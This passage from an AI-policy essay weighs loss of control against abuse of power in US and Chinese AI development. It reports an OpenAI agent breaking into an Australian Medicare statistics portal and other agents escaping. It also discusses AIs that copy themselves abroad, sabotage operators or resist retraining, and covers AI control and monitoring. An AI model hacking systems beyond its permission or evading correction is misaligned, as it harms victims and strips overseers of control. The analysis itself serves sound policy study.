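An essay posted on LessWrong in June 2026 concluded from this that a lower opinion of the Party's motives might be a reason to trust it more to stop a rogue system. If the Party cares above all about keeping power, it will see a superintelligence as a rival. The American government might act only after an employee had leaked evidence and the public was furious. The essay also pointed out that China had been willing to slow AI down for other reasons, turning away Nvidia's H200 chips, apparently to help its own chipmakers, and publicising court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI.

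These decisions suggest that winning the AI race isn't China's only priority, but neither was about losing control of AI. More worryingly, the people who could halt AI development may be watching for the wrong thing. When Patel asked what would make them order a halt, Shih's example was a flood of AI-generated material about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. A model that quietly copied itself to servers abroad and never mentioned politics might not alarm them.

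In China, an employee who notices a problem has to report it to superiors, because going public would invite punishment. The warning therefore gets through only if those superiors are willing to hear it and pass it on. The LessWrong essay conceded, with Chernobyl in mind, that officials might ignore a problem or fix it only superficially to avoid being known as troublemakers.

China's experience supports this concession. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a computer system that let hospitals report dangerous infections directly to Beijing, so that local officials could not hide them. But in December 2019, hospitals in Wuhan deferred to local health officials and did not use the system properly. Police then reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat group.

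*The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang, 2017) examines the limits on accidental deaths that China's central government set for each province from 2004. Exceeding a limit hurt officials' chances of promotion. Far fewer provinces reported totals just above their limit than just below it, which suggests that officials were adjusting the numbers.

Pressure from the central government can still save lives. By official figures, deaths in Chinese coal mines fell from almost 7,000 in 2002 to 333 in 2018, and it is hard to believe that hidden deaths account for the whole drop. But mining engineers know what makes a mine safe, so the government could tell officials what to do and close mines that didn't comply. Nobody can yet give such instructions for a frontier model. Regulators need to hear about failures they didn't expect, and officials who fear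 for their careers are unlikely to report them.

Shih himself gives reasons to doubt the optimistic conclusion. He says Xi now makes most decisions in groups where nearly everyone else ranks below him and doesn't dare to disagree. He also says the Party will accept a worse outcome for the public rather than lose some control, and sums up its attitude as "Some people die, whatever." A party like that would probably stop an AI it recognised as a threat to itself, but it might try much less hard to stop one that threatened only other people.

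### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. After failing to get private data from an Australian health institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

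The dates below come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
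| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |
| 23 November | The government releases the documents | 157 |

Apparently nobody knew about the Medicare breach for most of the first 54 days. OpenAI discovered it only because Hugging Face reported being attacked in July, which led OpenAI to review billions of old agent runs. If OpenAI had noticed the breach in June, it would have had some weeks to improve its testing environment before the July attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored or missed other signs of escaping agents in those weeks.

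OpenAI then knew about the breach for at least 29 days without telling Australia. No federal AI rule in the United States required it to tell anyone. Australia was also slow, taking nine days to pass the news from an inbox to the prime minister's office. Services Australia has a poor record with its own breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports on an audit of 165 breaches that the agency had to disclose to the privacy regulator. The agency took 50 days or more in 71% of them.

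OpenAI responded quickly once the public knew about the breach. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to apologise less than two weeks after the prime minister revealed it, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). Kwon said the company would now notify victims immediately, add monitoring during training and check its agents' tests back to November 2025. He also supported compulsory reporting of breaches. The emails became public because a senator requested them. The Australian government now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it plans for 2027.

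This is roughly what Rice predicted, though much of it happened in the Australian parliament rather than in Congress. American institutions did respond to the related attack on Hugging Face. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over it in November (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). But California's AI safety law did not cover the first rogue-agent hacks (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law does not treat a loss of control as reportable unless it causes death or injury, and the agents had only broken into computers.

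The Medicare case shows that even in an open society, a warning can take almost three months to reach the victim, and that public embarrassment can then lead a company to change its practices within weeks. We can't compare this with a Chinese case, because no Chinese company has disclosed a similar breach abroad.

### Who can safely raise the alarm?

Employees could have shortened the first delay if any of them had seen what the agent was doing. But an employee of a frontier developer who speaks out takes a considerable risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He stood to lose almost $2 million in shares because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, not because the law forced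 it to.

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer is breaking the law. That leaves a large gap for AI, because building a dangerous model is usually legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this in an open letter in June 2024.

California partly filled the gap in January 2026. Its frontier AI law protects certain employees who report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken a law, and requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed the protection to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw an agent breaking into a government website might not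 be protected.

The law also protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. So American whistleblowers, like Chinese ones, are supposed to report upward. But Americans can choose among several authorities, some run by the other party, and they risk being fired and sued if they go to the press, while whistleblowers in China could be imprisoned for it.

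In August 2026, no federal law specifically protected AI whistleblowers, though Congress was considering proposals that Sayidali and colleagues wanted to expand. Even with a good law, it would be hard to prove that a company had dismissed someone for raising concerns. They give the example of a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated to her objection, and outsiders have almost no way to check.

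People outside the companies can raise the alarm without risking their jobs, but they see much less than employees do. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could notice a missing document without knowing what it would have revealed.

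### When there is no second chance

Airlines became safe because investigators found the causes of one crash after another and manufacturers fixed them. The crashes killed people, but they left the investigators, the courts and the rest of the industry intact. Openness works well for accidents like these. A severe loss of control over an AI system could be different, because the system might prevent people from correcting the mistake that caused it.

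Whether a slow response is enough depends largely on how fast the failure spreads. Suppose an escaped agent copies itself from one computer to others and the number of copies doubles every week. After 83 days, the time OpenAI took to email Services Australia, there would be about 3,700 copies, which a determined government could probably hunt down. If the number doubled every three days, there would be more than 200 million. These rates are invented, and real copies would run out of suitable computers, but institutions that take three months to react could cope with the slower agent and not the faster one.

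Abuse of power usually takes many people and some time, even if AI reduces both, so a court or newspaper that finds out late may still be able to stop it. Pluralism can also deter abuse, because a president who expects to be exposed may never try it. The threat of exposure can deter developers from carelessness too, but not from mistakes they don't know they are making. A misaligned model may also behave well until it is too late to correct it.

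Even a clear warning doesn't guarantee a response. Rice used Covid as her example of Chinese secrecy, and that secrecy did delay the world's response. But by March 2020 Americans could read about the danger in a newspaper, and more than a million of them still died of the virus. That month Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he liked to play the danger down because he didn't want to create a panic.

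Dividing power can delay a response. It makes it harder for the government to act, which is useful if the fear is that a president will abuse AI. It's much less useful if the danger comes from companies that will carry on unless the government acts. Suppose three institutions each have an independent 50% chance of seeing a danger and wanting to act on it. If any one of them can raise the alarm, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%. But if all three have to agree before a safety rule becomes law, the chance that it does is 12.5%.

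In the United States, separate institutions can block or delay AI safety rules. California's legislature passed a stronger AI safety bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In June 2026 a House member introduced a bill to make frontier developers report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026), but developers still had no such federal duty at the end of the year. A party that controls every institution could pass the same rule in a week, although it could abolish the rule just as easily.

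Democratic politics can also reward speed. Voters notice new jobs and rising share prices, while a politician who prevents an accident has no visible result to show them. Rice put herself in the "run hard and run fast" camp, and thought rapid innovation was the only way to avoid surprises. That reasoning makes sense for surprises from a rival, but faster development leaves less time to look for surprises from one's own models.

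Khlaaf and West blame talk of a race with China for letting AI companies decide how much risk is acceptable. They cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate a risk, and the public and its representatives should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life.

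Khlaaf and West are sceptical of existential risk from AI, but their point about who decides matters even more to people who aren't. If an AI had a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk of death from it would equal Starr's upper limit. Most people would surely consider that risk much worse, because nobody would be left to learn from it. American voters have never had a chance to set a limit for either kind of risk from AI.

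## How do the two risks combine, and when does lowering one raise the other?

A president or chief executive can't use an AI system to dominate people unless the system follows orders. So if developers build a single superintelligence and then lose control of it, nobody can use it for catastrophic abuse.

Let m be the chance of a catastrophic loss of control, and a the chance of catastrophic abuse if control holds. Control holds with probability 1 − m, so abuse happens with probability (1 − m)a, and the total risk is:

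m + (1 − m)a

The formula treats the two catastrophes as equally bad, covers only one decisive system, and leaves out third-party misuse and harms short of catastrophe. With today's AI, both problems could happen at once, since a company could use one agent to spy on its critics while another agent escaped. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that a government can gain control at the people's expense, but that everyone can also lose control at once. The first case is abuse and belongs in a, and the second belongs in m.

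### How much does it matter who leads?

Suppose, for illustration, that m is 0.15 in both countries, and that a is 0.10 for America and 0.40 for China. The total risk is 0.15 + (0.85 × 0.10) = 0.235 if America builds the system, and 0.15 + (0.85 × 0.40) = 0.49 if China does. The other rows of the table change one number at a time.

| Invented assumptions | Total risk, America | Total risk, China |
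|---|---|---|
| m is 0.15 for both; a is 0.10 for America and 0.40 for China | 0.235 | 0.49 |
| As in the first row, but m is 0.80 for both | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| As in the first row, but the American m is 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| As in the first row, but China's a is 0.15 | 0.235 | 0.28 |
| As in the row above, but the American m is 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

If m is 0.80 for both countries, the gap between them falls from 0.255 to 0.06. The Chinese government is still four times as likely as the American one to abuse a system it controls, but each government would keep control only a fifth of the time. When m is the same in both countries, the gap is always 1 − m times the difference between their values of a.

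Deregulation could raise the American m without changing anything in China. With the first row's figures, the American advantage vanishes once the American m reaches about 0.43, nearly three times its original value. Repealing Biden's modest reporting rules is very unlikely to have raised it that much. But if China's a is only 0.15, the advantage vanishes at about 0.20, a rise of just five percentage points. The less difference someone sees between the two governments, the more their preference for American leadership depends on American developers being careful.

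### Why people who agree on the facts disagree on the race

People who agree about Xinjiang, the decline of Congress and DeepSeek's safety tests can still disagree about whether America should race, because none of those facts determines m, which is a forecast about systems nobody has built yet.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses the reasoning of people who have spoken about AI risk. Eight speakers argued that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, so any danger to civilisation comes from the people who use them. Someone who believes this would put m near zero, and it would then matter a great deal which government leads. According to the paper, people disagree partly about whether human misuse displaces the risk from autonomous systems or compounds it. In the formula, misuse compounds that risk, because a smaller m leaves more cases in which somebody could abuse the system.

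Racing may also raise the accident risk, m. Suppose America would build the decisive system first 60% of the time if it didn't race and 90% of the time if it did, with China first otherwise. With the numbers in the first row, not racing carries a total risk of about 0.34, so racing is safer only if it leaves m below about 0.24. If m starts at 0.80 instead, racing is safer only if it leaves m below about 0.82. Someone pessimistic about alignment should therefore accept only a very small increase in accident risk for the sake of winning, while an optimist can accept a much larger one.

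America's conduct can also affect the risk of a Chinese AI accident. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that Beijing may cut corners on safety if it sees American AI as a threat to the Party's rule, and that reassurance would give Chinese leaders more room to take precautions. They expect China to develop very powerful AI whatever America does, in which case Americans have a selfish reason to want Chinese developers to be careful. It is hard to reassure a government while promising to dominate it, so a policy meant to protect the world from Chinese abuse of power could make a Chinese accident more likely.

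### Is a dictatorship as bad as losing control?

Let w be how bad catastrophic abuse is compared with a catastrophic loss of control. The expected loss is then m + (1 − m)aw, which is the original formula when w is 1. If China's a is again 0.40 and abuse is only a tenth as bad as losing control, the American advantage disappears when the American m reaches about 0.18, compared with 0.43 when the two are equally bad. If abuse is twice as bad, the advantage lasts until the American m reaches about 0.79.

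The physicist Arthur Compton, who helped to lead the American atomic bomb project, thought extinction much worse than tyranny. Katzke and Futerman quote him discussing the fear that the first test would destroy the atmosphere. He said it was better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Humanity can recover from a dictatorship but not from extinction. However, an AI-enabled dictatorship might last forever, and an AI that took over might not kill everyone.

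Tom Davidson, one of the researchers who studied AI-enabled coups, leans towards the opposite view in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour. He adds that a person willing to seize the world is probably worse than average, and may be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson admits that an AI takeover would suggest alignment had failed, and that we know much less about what an AI would want than about what people want. He also worries that developers increasingly train models on automated tasks that reward success more than kindness. The OpenAI agents that broke into other organisations' systems fit this worry better than they fit his description of today's models as "really nice and ethical".

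A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had already concluded that a human takeover would probably be better than an AI takeover. I see no evidence that could settle the question.

Governments may weigh the outcomes differently from the people they govern. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America holds back. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build the system. But this calculation leaves out the danger that American leaders will abuse the system. If the chance that they abuse it is a, provided they keep control of it, the risk of building it is 0.10 + 0.90a, which is more than 0.20 once a is above about 11%. An American citizen who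 distrusts the government that much would be safer if it held back.

### The alignment dilemma

Two of Rendall's co-authors have examined whether making AI obey people also makes it more useful to tyrants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, begin with a dilemma. If developers fail to align AGI, it may seize power, because power helps with almost any goal. If they succeed, the people who control it may seize power instead. (They use "misuse" both for abuse of power by those who control an AI and for third-party misuse.)

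Setting up a dictatorship takes many steps, and nobody can rely on a system with its own goals to carry them out. Alignment makes an AI predictable enough for such a plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think several current techniques have this effect:

- **Learning from feedback.** People or other AI models rate a model's answers, and developers train it to give answers that would get better ratings. This makes models more helpful and honest, but a malicious owner could use the same method to reward loyalty. The researchers who developed one version, constitutional AI, acknowledged that it makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".
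- **Representation engineering.** Researchers find the pattern inside a model that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen it. They can weaken it just as easily. This requires access to the model's internal workings, so an ordinary customer can't do it, but the developer, a thief or anyone with an open-weight model can.
- **Corrigibility.** A corrigible system lets people correct its goals. Anyone in a position to correct it can also give it worse goals.

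The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that the danger follows from the definition of alignment, since a completely aligned AGI does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because developers could align a system with everyone's interests instead of the operators'. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned well enough not to take over without being reliable enough to run a dictatorship. Another system might still be dangerous by itself but obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic crime.

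They also distinguish two kinds of alignment. A statically aligned system shares its operators' current goals but may not adjust if those goals change. A dynamically aligned system does adjust, which makes it less likely to become misaligned but more useful to someone who later turns to tyranny. For these reasons, they say the tradeoff between the two risks depends on the technique and the circumstances and isn't logically necessary.

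The best objection is that leaving AI misaligned would be a terrible way to stop a dictator. If a stays the same, lowering m always lowers the total risk. Suppose better alignment reduces m from 0.80 to 0.15. With a at 0.10, the total falls from 0.82 to 0.235, and a would have to rise to about 0.79 to cancel the benefit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment may be worthwhile even if it always makes misuse more likely. The tradeoff matters more when accidents are already unlikely. If a new technique reduces m from 0.05 to 0.04, the benefit disappears if a rises from 0.10 to 0.11.

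Developers also use feedback training to teach models to refuse harmful requests, so it isn't obvious that the training helps criminals and tyrants overall. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a model never trained to be helpful would be much less dangerous. That is probably true, but no company will sell such a model, so the practical choice is between more and less reliable refusals. Their stronger argument is that a small amount of further training can remove the refusals.

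### One national project or several companies?

Some people want the United States or its allies to merge their frontier developers into a single project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is the most careful analysis of this idea. It concludes, with great uncertainty, that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

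A merger would end the race between American companies, which could improve safety, but regulation could slow that race without a merger. Competition also has some benefits, since rival companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause. But China might respond by pooling its own or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically difficult to stop and test the result.

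Security could improve, since there would be fewer systems to defend and more government help. But the project would also be a more tempting target, and if it were big enough it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had.

Forethought is more confident that a single project would make abuse of power more likely. When there are several companies, people outside each one have the expertise to notice if it trains a secretly loyal model, and customers can buy systems nearly as good as the best. A single project would have no rivals, less reason to sell its best models and a much closer working relationship with the president. Rules could require it to share access, but once its leaders had enough power, they could ignore those rules more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

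The authors put the chance of a misalignment catastrophe below 10%, and say that a much higher figure could change their conclusion. Suppose a merger would cut m by a third and double a. If m started at 0.15 and a at 0.10, the total risk would rise from 0.235 to 0.28, so the merger would be a mistake. If m started at 0.60 instead, the total would fall from 0.64 to 0.52, and the merger would be worth doing.

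I doubt that a merger would cut accidents by as much as a third, partly because everyone would then depend on the same models. The market is already so concentrated that a fault in one company's models could cause failures at many other companies at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together handled 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces.

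How the two risks combine depends a lot on how AI development is organised. Forethought suggests, as one option, a project that may only do the first stage of training and test for safety, and must share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Another option is to keep several companies but require them to get approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what would be desirable if the first AGI project might turn into a world government. It favours a temporary arrangement run by a coalition of democracies, with benefits and guarantees of sovereignty for countries outside the coalition. A president who wanted to abuse such a project would presumably need the help of other governments, but those governments would also have to agree before anyone could fix a safety problem.

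### What other policies do to each risk

The table gives my best guess at the effect of each policy. Few of these policies have had a real test.

| Policy | Accident risk | Abuse of power | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single national AI project | Uncertain | Higher | Whether others keep access to models nearly as good |
| Secrecy | Usually higher | Higher | Whether it protects only the model or also hides incidents and uses |
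| Government licensing | Lower if the tests are good | Could go either way | Whether officials must follow published rules and companies can appeal |
| Agreed slowdowns among companies | Lower | Usually lower | Whether the limits cover models used inside the companies |
| Open model weights | Probably higher for very capable models | Lower for abuse that depends on a monopoly | How much harm outsiders could do with the model |
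| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Little change, or higher if it resists correction | Lower | Who can retrain it, and what it does after refusing |
| Independent evaluators inside companies | Lower | Lower | Who pays them and who receives their reports |

Secrecy can protect a model from theft, which helps prevent misuse by third parties and preserves a lead. But hiding accidents and internal uses raises the risk of both accidents and abuse of power. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage this kind of secrecy, making public debate about the risks harder.

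Secrecy also makes it difficult for countries to agree on limits. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is rare. Inspectors have to see enough to know that a country is complying, but not so much that they learn military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence because other countries can already observe the huge data centres it would require. Governments could also keep the computers that train frontier models separate from those that run military AI. Inspection will become harder if developers learn to train frontier models across many small sites.

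Government licensing could keep an unsafe model off the market, but the informal licensing of 2026 also let officials delay models under standards that nobody outside the government could check.

Agreed slowdowns, such as those in Amodei's pacing plan, give developers time to fix faults and Congress and the courts time to respond. But if companies agree only to delay the public release of their models, the gap between the models their leaders can use and those available to everyone else will grow. Such a delay might prevent some accidents among customers but make abuse of power easier. A useful agreement therefore has to limit training and internal use too.

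Forethought has also proposed international limits on only the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI's ability to do AI research, while developers continue to improve helpful ones such as forecasting. This would reduce the downsides of slowing down if developers can separate the two kinds of capability, but Forethought isn't sure they can. Under a related proposal, America would pause frontier development for a month once AI crossed certain thresholds, and invite other countries to draft treaties.

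Open weights prevent a developer or government from keeping a model to itself, and let independent researchers study its safety. They also let anyone remove its safeguards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that lowering one of the two risks will raise the other in at least some realistic cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated access nor wide access is automatically safe. Open weights seem a good protection against monopoly as long as criminals can do only limited harm with the model, but a bad one if a single user could start a pandemic with it.

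**AI that refuses unlawful orders** would make abuse of power harder. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would need to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. But a system that overrules its operators when it thinks they are wrong may also resist them when they are right. An AI that declines to help with a coup but lets people switch it off adds little accident risk, while one that sabotages its operators or copies itself to escape retraining could cause the loss of control that developers fear.

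Someone independent would still have to control retraining, so that a ruler couldn't remove the AI's scruples. But the operators could keep the power to switch the AI off immediately in an emergency.

### Measures that lower both risks

Independent evaluators inside companies are the most promising policy in the table. With enough access, they could look for agents that escape monitoring, models with hidden loyalties, and executives who use an unreleased model for their own ends. They need to examine how the company uses its models as well as how the models behave, because a perfectly obedient model could pass every alignment test and still help its owner rig an election. They should report to Congress or the courts as well as the White House, in case the president is abusing AI.

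Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think social measures like this are often better than technical ones because they rarely lower one risk by raising the other. These measures include weakening the race, slowing particularly dangerous kinds of development, making companies liable for harm and requiring outside risk assessments before release. They expect such measures to do more against misuse than against a sudden takeover, because laws can't restrain a system already powerful enough to ignore them. Rules meant to prevent a takeover therefore have to work before anyone switches such a system on.

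Another recommendation is that AI companies check who their customers are. This could stop a criminal from using a powerful model, but it would also give the government a list of people to watch. I count it as a measure against third-party misuse that could make abuse of power easier, unless officials needed a warrant to see the records.

Two kinds of technical work look useful against both risks. Robustness research tries to keep a model behaving as intended in unfamiliar situations or when people try to trick it. AI control tries to limit the damage a system can do even if it is misaligned, for example by having another model check its actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung prefer these to techniques that give developers finer control over a model's goals. But robustness preserves bad goals as well as good ones, and a company's own monitors will do little to stop its chief executive. The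 same monitoring would be useful against both escaped agents and the people giving the orders if executives couldn't delete the logs and outside evaluators could read them.
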